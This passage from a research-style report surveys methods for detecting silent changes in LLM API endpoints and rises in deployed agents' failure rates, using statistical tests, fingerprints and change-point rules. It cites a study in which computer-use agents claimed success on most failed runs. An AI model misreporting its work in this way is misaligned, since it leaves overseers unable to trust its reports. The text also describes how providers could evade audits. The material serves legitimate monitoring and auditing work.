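The first two intervals overlap, so the clearest advantage of the log probabilities over the algebra questions is their lower price. They were also better at detecting very small changes. They reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while about 6% had to be removed for the algebra questions to do so and half for MMD. The log probabilities could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

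The costs are for one pass an hour through each method's prompts, at GPT-4.1's prices. But each comparison in the accuracy tests used ten passes from each model, so an auditor making one pass an hour would need ten hours of new data to match that accuracy.

### How often live endpoints changed

The low price let Chauvin and colleagues monitor 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each day's replies with the previous day's. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

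| Provider | Changes per endpoint per year | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
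| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All providers | 0.86 | 37 | 189 | 42.8 |

Most of these counts are too small for a ranking. Crusoe's rate is based on a single change, and DeepSeek's on about a month of data. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable.

The researchers asked some of the providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, it is unclear how many of the 37 suspected changes were real or what they were. At least one may have been trivial. On a Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text.

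An assessor can still use the overall rate to get a starting value for q, the chance of a silent change. The agent in the six-version ledger takes ten weeks to complete 2,000 tasks. If changes arrive at a constant 0.86 a year, the chance of at least one in that time is 1 − e^(−0.86 × 10/52), or about 15%. At Fireworks' rate, it is about 35%. The study found no changes at OpenAI in 6.9 endpoint-years, for which the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.43 a year, or 8% over ten weeks. All three percentages exceed the 5% in the earlier example, and the study's strict threshold must have excluded many smaller changes.

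Monitoring can reduce this chance. Suppose q starts at 15% and a monitor that catches 90% of changes stays silent for ten weeks. If false alarms are negligible, the chance of an undetected change falls to

0.15 × 0.1 / (0.15 × 0.1 + 0.85) ≈ 1.7%.

A monitor that catches half of changes would leave it at about 8%. Nobody has measured the detection rate on live endpoints, because that would require providers to disclose every change.

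### Inputs on the border between two answers

Most endpoints do not return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that achieves similar sensitivity from text alone. The method searches for border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely next token.

Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so each appears half the time, and a small update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the split moves only to 50.25% and 49.75%, a change that would take a huge number of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, the favoured token becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other and appears almost every time.

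Their theory explains why the tie matters. With two candidate tokens, the formula for the strength of the signal relative to the noise in each response reduces to

SNR² = p(1 − p) × (δ/T)²,

where p is the probability of the first token and δ is how far the update moves the gap between the two scores. At a tie, p(1 − p) is ¼, so the signal grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. If one token is ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, and the signal disappears.

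Exact ties between top-scoring tokens should be almost impossible, but rounding and fluctuating scores make them fairly common. The researchers sent random one-token prompts to 131 endpoints, trying each prompt three times at a temperature of zero, and kept those that produced more than one answer as border inputs. They found at least one border input within 1,000 prompts on 73% of the endpoints.

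One way to monitor an endpoint is to collect 50 reference responses for each of five border inputs and later compare three new responses for each with them. Even if the model hasn't changed, a border input with two equally likely answers gives the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time, so relying on one input would cause many false alarms. The chance of this happening on all five inputs is only about 0.1%.

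The method reached an AUC of 0.90 on altered versions of nine open models, at $2.20 a year. That price covers all 15 requests every hour, whereas the $0.14 for log probabilities covers one. In this second study, MMD reached 0.88 at $67 a year once the researchers set the temperature to zero, so its score of 0.670 in the first study was partly due to poor settings.

The researchers then checked 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study, though the period was short and the endpoints were different. Together AI had announced one of the changes in its public changelog. On 29 January 2026, it redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to one with 14 billion.

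### Checking an endpoint against an authentic copy

If a model's weights are public, an auditor can run a copy and compare its answers with the endpoint's. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt once to the endpoint and 100 times to their copy. They score every response by how high its tokens tend to rank among the copy's predictions for the next token. Then they rank the endpoint's score among the copy's 100 scores.

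If the endpoint serves the same model in the same way, its response is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Over many prompts, the percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test measures how far they depart from an even spread. With n prompts and the percentiles r₁ to rₙ in ascending order, it computes

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)².

An unusually large ω² means that the endpoint differs from the copy.

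Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to an altered model from none to all, and averaged the detection power over that range. Average power was 0.86 to 0.90 for hidden system prompts that encourage harmful answers and 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three models, but only 0.05 to 0.13 for 8-bit versions. For two of the three 8-bit models, none of the methods they compared reliably detected the change.

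Formatting is less likely to cause a false alarm with the rank test than with MMD. In one live test, MMD flagged a Mistral endpoint every time because the service dropped a space at the start of each response. With the space restored, MMD flagged it only 21% of the time. The rank test needs 100 short responses from the endpoint, but the auditor also has to generate 10,000 on its own hardware.

Honest providers can also serve the same weights with a different temperature, a repetition penalty or a default system prompt. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *API-TAIL* that an audit has to allow for all of these differences. When they calibrated the rank test and MMD to do so, neither caught any of the simulated cases in which a different model answered 10% of 200 requests.

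Their own method measures how improbable each response is under an authentic copy of the model, corrects for an overall shift in temperature, and counts the responses that still look unusual. On 26 endpoints presumed to be serving the claimed model, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The method caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, with endpoint charges of less than $0.16 per audit. But in one set-up with long responses, it almost never detected the claimed model's previous release, even when that release answered a quarter of requests.

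### Behavioural fingerprints

A fingerprint is a stored summary of how an endpoint responds to a fixed set of prompts. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that sends 800 short requests for each fingerprint. The monitor converts the first token of every response into a list of numbers and compares fingerprints by energy distance, which resembles MMD but uses distances instead of similarities. The auditor doesn't need log probabilities, an authentic copy of the model or special prompts for each endpoint.

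A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every hour, would produce about 438 false alarms a year. Leshin and colleagues therefore add up the evidence from successive fingerprints and raise an alarm only when the total passes a threshold.

In controlled tests, the monitor detected a change of model family, model version, serving software or numerical precision at the next fingerprint. It needed 18 hourly fingerprints to detect a small drop in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. It raised no false alarms, but the tests were few and were run by the monitor's own makers. A live case from December 2025 is more persuasive. The monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

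Another type of fingerprint is meant to identify the model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used LLMmap, which compares an endpoint's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. They examined unofficial resellers that offer cheap access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer does not sell access. Of 24 endpoints, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

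When Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on endpoints whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of those serving the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions. MMD wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. At LLMmap's false-alarm rate, 24 endpoints serving the advertised model would produce fewer than one failure on average, so chance cannot explain the 11 observed. Still, a match does not prove which model ran, and results from unofficial resellers are weak evidence about the developers' own endpoints.

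The table compares typical tests from these studies by the access they require and the number of requests they make to the endpoint.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Requests per test |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | Reference responses from the past or from an authentic copy | 250 |
| Log probabilities | An endpoint that returns them | 10 |
| Border inputs | Control of the temperature and a visible first token | 15, after an initial search |
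| Rank-based test | An authentic copy | 100 |
| API-TAIL | An authentic copy | 200 |
| Behavioural fingerprint | Text output and an earlier fingerprint | 800 |

### Missing access and hidden reasoning

The most sensitive methods rely on features that many providers do not offer. In the log-probability study, only 23% of the endpoints that responded through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require a limit of at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own interface. That could raise the cost of hourly tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year, which is still negligible. The lack of log probabilities is a much bigger obstacle. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin wants providers to return them at least for open-weight and older models, because providers have little reason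 to fear that someone will use the data to copy those models.

Border inputs need a temperature close to zero, so auditors can't use them with GPT-6 Astra or on Anthropic's latest interface. In those cases, auditors have to use methods that work at the provider's default temperature, which usually need more requests.

Reasoning models are harder to audit because they write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The auditor may have to pay for that reasoning, and random choices within it can change the first word of the answer. If the provider hides the reasoning, the auditor cannot see the first token the model produced, which is why Chauvin and colleagues could not test two open-weight reasoning models on Amazon Bedrock for border inputs.

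### Providers that try to avoid detection

A dishonest provider could recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. A prompt containing only the letter "x", sent every hour, would be easy to spot. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary user prompts to avoid this, but they have not tested their method against a provider that knows how it works.

Mixing in a small share of answers from a cheaper model also makes detection harder. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of requests an auditor needs:

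m = ln(1/d) / (s × g),

where s is the share of requests that go to the substitute, g is the chance that one of its responses gives it away, and d is the acceptable chance of missing it. If s is 10%, g is 20% and d is 5%, the auditor needs about 150 requests. If s is 1%, it needs about 1,500. The formula looks for a single telltale response, so the auditor would need more if genuine responses sometimes look suspicious too.

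Evasion matters less for the silent changes in 2025, because companies that introduce bugs by accident are not trying to hide them from a monitor. If a provider is determined to cheat, hardware or cryptographic proof of which model ran would be stronger evidence than any test of outputs.

### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm does not show whether the agent has become less reliable or less safe. Parasail's hardware change triggered an alarm but may not have affected customers at all. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on coding problems, differences in MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

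The opposite mistake, missing a real difference, is more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues found that three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's own endpoint, yet LLMmap identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under one jailbreak, Google's endpoint scored 0.90 on a scale of harmfulness, while the resellers' endpoints scored about 0.67. A researcher who tested only a reseller's version would have underestimated the risk from the official one.

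Short test prompts can miss changes that affect only certain requests. If a provider weakens a safety filter that acts only on dangerous questions, the reply to a prompt like "x" will probably stay the same. An auditor who cares about such questions has to include them in the test. Whenever the test indicates a change, the deployer should rerun its own evaluations.

Finally, all of these tests examine only the endpoint, but customers use the whole agent. A monitor that sends "x" directly to the endpoint bypasses the deployer's system prompt, software, tools and memory, so it would have missed the obsolete instructions behind Grok's posts in July 2025. An outsider could send test prompts to the agent instead, but ordinary updates and new memories would also change its answers. To find out whether any of those changes made the agent worse, someone has to measure how often it fails.

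## How fast can a rise in an agent's failure rate be detected?

A log of an agent's task results usually contains mostly successes and an occasional failure. When the agent gets worse, the failures come closer together. Online change-point detection is a family of statistical rules that check for this after every new result. Factories have used such rules for quality control since the 1920s.

A detection rule's false-alarm interval is the average exposure between alarms when nothing has changed. Its detection delay is the exposure between a change and the alarm. Requiring more evidence before an alarm lengthens both, so false alarms become rarer but real changes take longer to detect.

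Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for monitoring deployed language models by scoring each interaction, for example on whether the answer was correct, and looking for shifts in the sequence of scores. The paper contains no experiments, so the case for such a monitor depends on how quickly detection rules can catch a shift in theory and how well agents meet the rules' assumptions.

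### The CUSUM rule

The standard rule is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It compares the agent's old failure rate, p₀, with a higher rate, p₁, that the deployer wants to detect. After each task, the monitor does three things:

1. It computes the log-likelihood ratio z, which measures how much better the higher rate explains the result. A failure gives z = ln(p₁/p₀), which is positive. A success gives z = ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is slightly negative.
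2. It adds z to a running score, and resets the score to zero if the total is negative.
3. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold b.

For a rise from 1% to 2%, each failure adds 0.693 to the score and each success subtracts about 0.010. If the score is zero and the agent fails once, the score rises to 0.69. Thirty successes then lower it to 0.39, and a second failure raises it to 1.08. Without the second failure, the score would have returned to zero 69 successes after the first failure.

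While the agent fails 1% of the time, the score tends to fall and keeps returning to zero. At 2%, it climbs by about 0.0039 per task on average. The reset matters because nobody knows when the failure rate will change. Without it, a year of good results would push the score far below zero, and the agent would have to fail many times to bring it back to zero.

### The minimum delay

The average climb per task after the change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two failure distributions:

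D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

It measures how much evidence each task provides. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, show that a threshold of ln γ guarantees a false-alarm interval of at least γ tasks. The score then takes roughly

ln γ / D

tasks to reach the threshold. They also give this as the approximate minimum delay for any rule, in the limit of very long false-alarm intervals.

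If the failure rate doubles from 1% to 2% and one false alarm is allowed per 10,000 tasks, D is 0.00391 and ln 10,000 is 9.21, so the delay is about 2,350 tasks. If the rate doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 and one false alarm is allowed per million tasks, D is 0.0000386 and the delay is about 360,000 tasks.

At these false-alarm intervals, however, the formula overestimates the delay. In the 1% case, a threshold of 9.21 produces a false alarm only about once in 4 million tasks. If failures are independent and the deployer knows the old rate, it can calculate the threshold that gives one false alarm per 10,000 tasks, which is about 3.3. CUSUM then needs about 670 tasks on average to detect the doubling, even if the score is at zero when the rate changes. When both rates are known, no other rule with the same false-alarm interval has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM.

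| Rise in failure rate | False-alarm interval | Delay from the formula | Delay with the exact threshold | Exact delay at 200 tasks a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 10,000 tasks | 220 tasks | 110 tasks | 4 days |
| 1% to 2% | 10,000 tasks | 2,350 tasks | 670 tasks | Just over 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 | 1,000,000 tasks | 360,000 tasks | 67,000 tasks | More than 6 years |

The first row matches the silent change partway through version 6 of the ledger, which the totals did not show. A CUSUM designed for that rise would have gained about 20 points over the last 500 tasks, more than twice the cautious threshold of 9.21.

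### Rare failures and short-lived versions

With exact thresholds, both doublings take about 13 failures to detect. The number of tasks matters only because it determines how long those failures take to accumulate. Thirteen failures may be tolerable for everyday mistakes but not for severe ones, which any sensible deployer would investigate after the first. CUSUM is therefore of little use for detecting a modest rise in severe failures.

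A monitor can still detect a huge rise. If the rate of severe failures jumps from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, even the pessimistic formula gives a delay of only about 380 tasks, during which about four severe failures would occur. If a monitor has raised no alarm for several months, that is good evidence against a hundredfold rise but almost no evidence against a doubling.

Large deployers can detect a rise sooner because they handle more tasks. A company that handles 10,000 tasks a week would detect a doubling of severe failures in about seven weeks instead of six years, if it noticed every failure. A small deployer can't match that speed by using a better algorithm.

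Frequent changes can also replace a bad version before CUSUM detects it. The agent that changes every three weeks completes only 600 tasks per configuration, slightly fewer than the 670 that CUSUM needs on average to detect a doubling from 1%. Roughly half the time, the next change would come before the alarm. If that change restored the old failure rate, the score would fall back to zero and the deployer might never learn about the bad version. If the higher rate persisted, the alarm would come while a later version was running, and the deployer could easily blame that version instead. The last time the score was at zero is a better estimate of when the change happened than the date of the alarm.

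Restarting the monitor for each version does not solve this, because the deployer still has to supply the old failure rate. Wang and Xie assume plenty of data from before the change. But with 6 failures in 600 tasks, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.4% to 2.2%, so the deployer cannot tell whether the rate was 1% or 2%. If the deployer assumes a rate of 1% but the agent has always failed 1.5% of the time, the exact threshold produces a false alarm about every 1,600 tasks instead of every 10,000.

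### When the size of the rise is unknown

CUSUM also requires the deployer to choose the higher rate in advance. If a monitor is designed to detect 5%, its running total starts to climb only when the failure rate exceeds about 2.5%, so it would probably take a very long time to detect a rise to 2%. Designing for a small rise is safer, though it slows the detection of larger ones. With the cautious threshold, a monitor designed for 2% would detect a rise to 5% in about 370 tasks, compared with 220 for one designed for 5%.

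The deployer can also run several CUSUMs in parallel, each designed for a different rate. The generalised likelihood ratio method tries every possible starting date and new rate, then uses the best fit. This requires keeping old data. Limiting the method to a window of recent tasks saves memory, but the window must cover at least ln γ/D tasks for the smallest rise of interest, which is 2,350 tasks in the 1% to 2% case. An adaptive CUSUM continually estimates the new rate from recent tasks and needs a shorter window.

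All of these methods still raise a yes-or-no alarm. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate a probability for every possible "run length", the number of tasks since the last change. They start with a hazard rate H, the chance that a change comes at any given task. For an agent that changes every 600 tasks on average, H is 1/600. After each result, the algorithm updates the probabilities:

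- To get the probability that a run continues, it multiplies the run's previous probability by how likely that run made the new result, and then by 1 − H.
- To get the probability that a change has just happened, it does the same with H instead of 1 − H and adds up the products for all runs.
- It rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the prior for a new version is equivalent to having seen 1 failure in 100 tasks. A run of 600 tasks with 6 failures gives a 7/700 = 1% chance of failure on the next task. A run of 50 tasks with 3 failures gives 4/150, or about 2.7%. If the next task fails, the probability of the shorter run relative to the longer one is multiplied by about 2.7.

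The result suits an assessor who needs to know how much of the record describes the current agent. But the algorithm does not guarantee any particular false-alarm interval, and its output depends on H and the prior. It also treats the failure rates before and after a change as unrelated, which discards useful evidence because most prompt edits probably change the failure rate only slightly.

Adams and MacKay tried the method on rare events, using the dates of coal-mining explosions that killed at least ten men between 1851 and 1962. That record is much longer than any deployed agent will produce. They marked an 1887 safety law on the results but did not measure how soon the method would have detected its effect.

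### When failures come in clusters

The exact thresholds assume that failures are independent. Five failures in a row reach a threshold of 3.3, so one corrupted document that makes five consecutive tasks fail would trigger an alarm.

Failures may also cluster within a conversation. In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 benchmark tasks one after another in long conversations. They fitted a hidden Markov model, in which the chance of success depends on an unseen state that can persist from task to task. For Claude's reasoning tasks they used three states, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. The worst state had a 94% chance of continuing to the next task, so on average it would last about 16 tasks and produce about 14 failures. One such stretch would push the CUSUM for a rise from 1% to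 2% past even its cautious threshold.

The evidence that these patches are real is weak. On held-out later tasks, the three-state model predicted Claude's results almost no better than a model with independent failures, and the independent model predicted best for two of the four combinations of AI model and subject. Shuffling Claude's reasoning results should have broken up any patches and narrowed the 95% interval for its reliability, but the interval widened slightly, from 0.218 to 0.228. The three-state model's interval may therefore be wider than the independent model's because it has more parameters. The hidden Markov model predicted much better on simulated data with real patches, so a deployer could usefully try it on its own logs.

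E-detectors offer a false-alarm guarantee that does not require independence. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, explain them partly in terms of gambling. Imagine a gambler who adds a dollar to a pot before every task and bets the whole pot that the failure rate has risen from 1% to 2%. If the agent fails, the pot doubles. If it succeeds, the pot shrinks by about 1%. After n tasks, the pot is

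Mₙ = Lₙ(Mₙ₋₁ + 1),

where Lₙ is 2 after a failure and 0.98/0.99 after a success.

If the true chance of failure is 1%, each bet is fair, because 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1. If the chance is lower, the gambler loses on average. Either way, the pot is worth no more on average than the dollars put into it, so an alarm at $10,000 comes, on average, after at least 10,000 tasks. This holds even if the failure rate varies and earlier results influence later ones, as long as the chance of failure on the next task, given everything so far, never exceeds 1%.

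When the size of the rise is unknown, the gambler can split each dollar among bets on different rates. Shin and colleagues used 69 such bets to monitor the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose chance of winning varied with injuries and form. They assumed the team had at most a 49% chance of winning each game and looked for a rise above 51%, with a false-alarm interval of at least 1,000 games. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team. The method worked on real data, though the researchers already knew about the improvement when they chose the example.

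E-detectors also limit the chance of an early false alarm, which an average can hide. A rule that has a 50% chance of a false alarm on the first task, and otherwise waits until task 19,999, has an average false-alarm interval of 10,000 tasks. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) shows that e-detectors cannot achieve a long average interval in this way. With the $10,000 threshold, the chance of a false alarm in the first n tasks is at most n/10,000, so an agent that changes after 600 tasks has at most a 6% chance of a false alarm before the change.

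But the guarantee can fail when failures come in runs. An agent that fails only 1% of the time over a year may still have an 84% chance of failing again once a run of failures has begun. The deployer could raise the assumed baseline failure rate to allow for such runs, but this would make the monitor much less sensitive. Counting whole conversations instead of tasks is often better, because a run of failures within one conversation then counts as a single failure.

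### Changing users, slow drift and many monitors

A change in the mix of tasks can trigger an alarm even if the agent has not changed. Suppose an agent fails 0.5% of easy tasks and 5.5% of hard ones. If hard tasks rise from 10% to 30% of its work, its overall failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%.

The deployer can avoid this by giving each task type its own baseline. For a monitor that looks for a doubling, a failure still adds 0.693, but a success subtracts 0.060 on a hard task and 0.005 on an easy one. A change in the mix of tasks then no longer pushes the score up. This works only if the version record includes the task type, and it can't help with a new task type that has no baseline.

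Gradual drift has no single change point. If the failure rate rises steadily from 1% to 2% over 20 weeks, the 1% to 2% CUSUM starts to climb on average only after about nine weeks, when the rate passes 1.44%. Comparing each week with the week before would be worse, because every step is tiny. A deployer who keeps updating the baseline from recent data may never get an alarm at all. Xie points out that fixed baselines can also be inadequate when agents learn or face changing inputs, so the deployer has to decide which gradual changes are acceptable. (Drift in graded answer quality needs a different model.)

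Monitoring many customers or task types separately multiplies the false alarms. If 50 customers each send 200 tasks a week, and each customer's monitor raises a false alarm about once every 10,000 tasks, the deployer should expect about one false alarm a week. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) suggests that controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, may be more useful. That suits a team that can investigate ten alarms a month and would accept one of them being false.

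Separate monitors are a poor choice when a provider's silent change affects every customer at once. Pooling the 50 customers gives 10,000 tasks a week, so a doubling of the failure rate from 1% would take about half a day to detect instead of three weeks. Separate monitors are also dependent on one another because the customers share an endpoint, and most existing methods for many data streams assume independence, according to *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025). A sensible arrangement is one pooled monitor for changes that affect everyone and a separate monitor for each important tool or task type.

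### Failures that nobody sees, or that people report late

These delays hold only if someone notices every failure immediately. *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface, found that 64 of 71 failed runs on the OSWorld benchmark ended with the agent claiming success, and none ended with it admitting failure. A deployer who relied on the agent's own reports would have counted none of these failures.

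Human review is more reliable but slower. If reviewers check a random 10% of tasks, CUSUM needs 6,700 tasks instead of 670, which takes about eight months at 200 tasks a week. If they check every task but notice only half of the failures, the delay given by the formula roughly doubles, from 2,350 to 4,700 tasks.

An update can even hide a rise in the failure rate completely if it also changes how easy failures are to spot. Suppose an agent fails 1% of the time and reviewers notice half of its failures. An update then doubles the failure rate but makes wrong answers more convincing, so reviewers notice only a quarter of them. The recorded failure rate is 0.5% both before and after the update, so no statistical rule applied to those records can detect the change.

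A second language model can help with the checking. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combined a limited number of human labels with a monitoring model's judgements. In one experiment, a small question-answering model received gradually harder prompts, and its error risk passed the allowed level at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the comparison method did so at about step 530. That shortens the delay by only about 12%, but the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target throughout.

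Late reports make the score too low, because the monitor counts a wrong refund as a success until a customer reports it. The deployer could wait four weeks before scoring each task, but that adds four weeks to every detection delay. It could instead count only failures reported within a week and compare them with a baseline counted the same way. This is faster, but it becomes inaccurate if customers start reporting failures more quickly or more slowly than before.

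### Watching for commoner warning signs

Severe failures are too rare for a deployer to detect a rise in them quickly, so the deployer may prefer to track precursors, which are more common events that may signal severe failures. Pan and colleagues recommend monitoring human overrides, abstentions, tool errors and unusual sequences of tool calls. If a permission check blocks an unsafe action in 1 task out of 100, and blocked actions double whenever severe failures do, the deployer can detect the doubling in 670 tasks instead of 67,000.

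Whether blocked actions and severe failures rise together depends on what changed. Suppose an agent attempts an unsafe action in 1% of tasks and the permission check misses 1% of those attempts, so severe failures occur in 1 task out of 10,000. If an update makes the agent attempt twice as many unsafe actions, blocked actions and severe failures both double, and blocked actions work well as a precursor. If an update instead makes the permission check miss 2% of attempts, severe failures also double, but blocked actions fall from 0.99% to 0.98% of tasks, which would make the agent look slightly safer.

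Human overrides are an imperfect measure of failure because people may intervene less as they come to trust the system, a weakness shared by disengagements in self-driving cars. Run length can also mislead. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that much of the reported performance of failure monitors comes from simple regularities, such as failed runs being longer. But a silent update that made the agent double-check its work would also lengthen its runs, possibly while making it more reliable.

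Some researchers use CUSUM within a single run to catch a failing agent before it finishes. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies it to signals from each step, with a baseline learned only from healthy runs. *CURA* combines signals such as effort, reasoning and changes on the screen. At one setting, it detected 42.3% of failed runs, typically 31 steps before the end, with false alarms on 6.6% of successful ones.

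That may be good enough to decide when to call in a human, but counting these alarms is a bad way to track the failure rate. A precursor is useful for that only if it is rare in successful runs as well as common in failed ones. At *CURA*'s reported rates, an agent that fails 1% of the time would trigger alarms on 6.96% of runs, and one that fails 2% of the time would trigger them on 7.31%. Most of those alarms would be false. By the formula, detecting the difference takes about 95,000 tasks, 40 times as many as counting the failures themselves.

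Little published evidence shows that any precursor tracks severe failures in deployed agents. A deployer cannot easily collect its own evidence, because checking whether severe failures double when blocked actions double requires as many severe failures as detecting the doubling directly. It is more practical to test the link in a sandbox by deliberately weakening the agent or its permission check and seeing which signals change.

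### Using an endpoint alarm to start a test

An endpoint monitor can often raise an alarm within hours or days of a change. The deployer can then test whether the agent has become less reliable, without waiting for failures to accumulate in normal use.

Suppose the agent has a well-established failure rate of 1% on a fixed set of representative tasks. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2% takes about 800 runs. The agent would take four weeks to handle that many customer tasks, but the deployer can do the test runs in parallel overnight, for about $1,000 at the earlier price of $1.25 a task. The endpoint studies found that endpoints changed roughly one to two and a half times a year on average, so the deployer would seldom have to pay for these tests.

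Targeted tests can be much smaller. On a set of difficult refund cases where the agent normally fails 10% of the time, about 70 runs are enough to detect a rise to 20%. The deployer should choose several such sets in advance, covering the tools and task types where a failure would do the most harm.

The alarm should also affect what the agent may do while the tests run. Xie lists human review, a fallback system and suspending a feature as possible responses. Guarantees from before the change may also have to lapse until someone re-establishes them, Xie adds. For example, the deployer could require human approval for refunds until the refund tests pass. It could also respond to the alarm by raising H in a Bayesian detector for that day, so that fewer failures would confirm a change.

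An outcome monitor is still needed for changes elsewhere in the configuration. Passing the tests is also weak evidence that severe failures are rare. If none occurs in 800 representative runs, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 270 on their rate.

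## How long does an evaluation of a deployed agent stay valid?

A round of testing measures an agent's reliability at one moment. If the agent then changes without setting off an alarm, the result becomes less trustworthy each week. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) tried to measure how fast this happens by studying Zara, an agent that conducts live video job interviews for micro1, which recruits people for AI-training and other remote work.

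From March to August 2026, the company's reviewers graded 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about one every two weeks. Their checklist covered nine areas, including latency, audio quality and conversation structure. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine scores into an index. They also had a log of changes to the agent's code and daily counts of support tickets.

The study is not independent of micro1. Esposito is the company's chief economist, according to a short Tech Policy Press biography, *Mark Esposito*, and the company's sales page for Zara quotes him praising the product. Both authors had also written a paper with micro1's chief executive. That paper, *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), argued that AI will keep needing human evaluation, which suits a company that recruits people for such work. Still, the study of Zara includes some results unfavorable to the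 company, such as a rise in serious failures in spring and no proof that the evaluations improved the agent.

### A hidden level that drifts

The model treats reliability as a hidden level, θ, that moves every week:

θ next week = θ this week + effect of deployments + unexplained movement.

The unexplained movement averages zero, and its variance per week is the drift rate, q. It covers everything the company's own records miss, including unlogged settings, a vendor's silent updates and changes in who is being interviewed. Reviewers observe the level only indirectly:

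score = θ + reviewer's severity + noise.

Suppose that the estimate of θ has variance P just after an evaluation. Each week adds another q, so after s weeks the variance is P + qs. If the company cares about changes of size D, the evaluation stops being useful when the uncertainty is as large as D:

P + qs = D², so s = (D² − P)/q.

For Zara, the standard deviation of a week's unexplained movement was 0.086, so its square, q, is about 0.0074. The unit is the standard deviation of scores across individual interviews. Their forecasts imply that P was about 0.003. They set D at 0.20, the largest change in the index around any deployment, so (D² − P)/q is (0.04 − 0.003)/0.0074, or five weeks. The drift rate is so uncertain that the 95% interval runs from 1 to 21 weeks.

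The answer also depends heavily on D. A company that cared about changes of 0.10 would need a new evaluation after about a week, while one that cared only about changes of 0.30 could wait nearly 12 weeks. The value of 0.20 comes from comparing only two batches before a deployment with two after it.

The rate of serious failures also becomes uncertain quickly. Reviewers flagged a critical failure, such as a dropped session, in about 2.5% of interviews by August. After four weeks without an evaluation, that estimate would have a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points.

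### The evaluation-interval rule

Frequent evaluations cost money, and infrequent ones leave the company acting on old information. If a batch costs c and the company evaluates every h weeks, the average weekly cost is

c/h + κ(P + qh/2),

where κ converts squared error in the estimate into money lost per week. The term qh/2 is there because the extra variance grows from zero to qh between evaluations. When sampling noise is small compared with drift, P hardly depends on h, and the cost is lowest at

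h = √(2c/(κq)).

A company should therefore evaluate twice as often if the drift rate is four times as high, and half as often if a batch costs four times as much.

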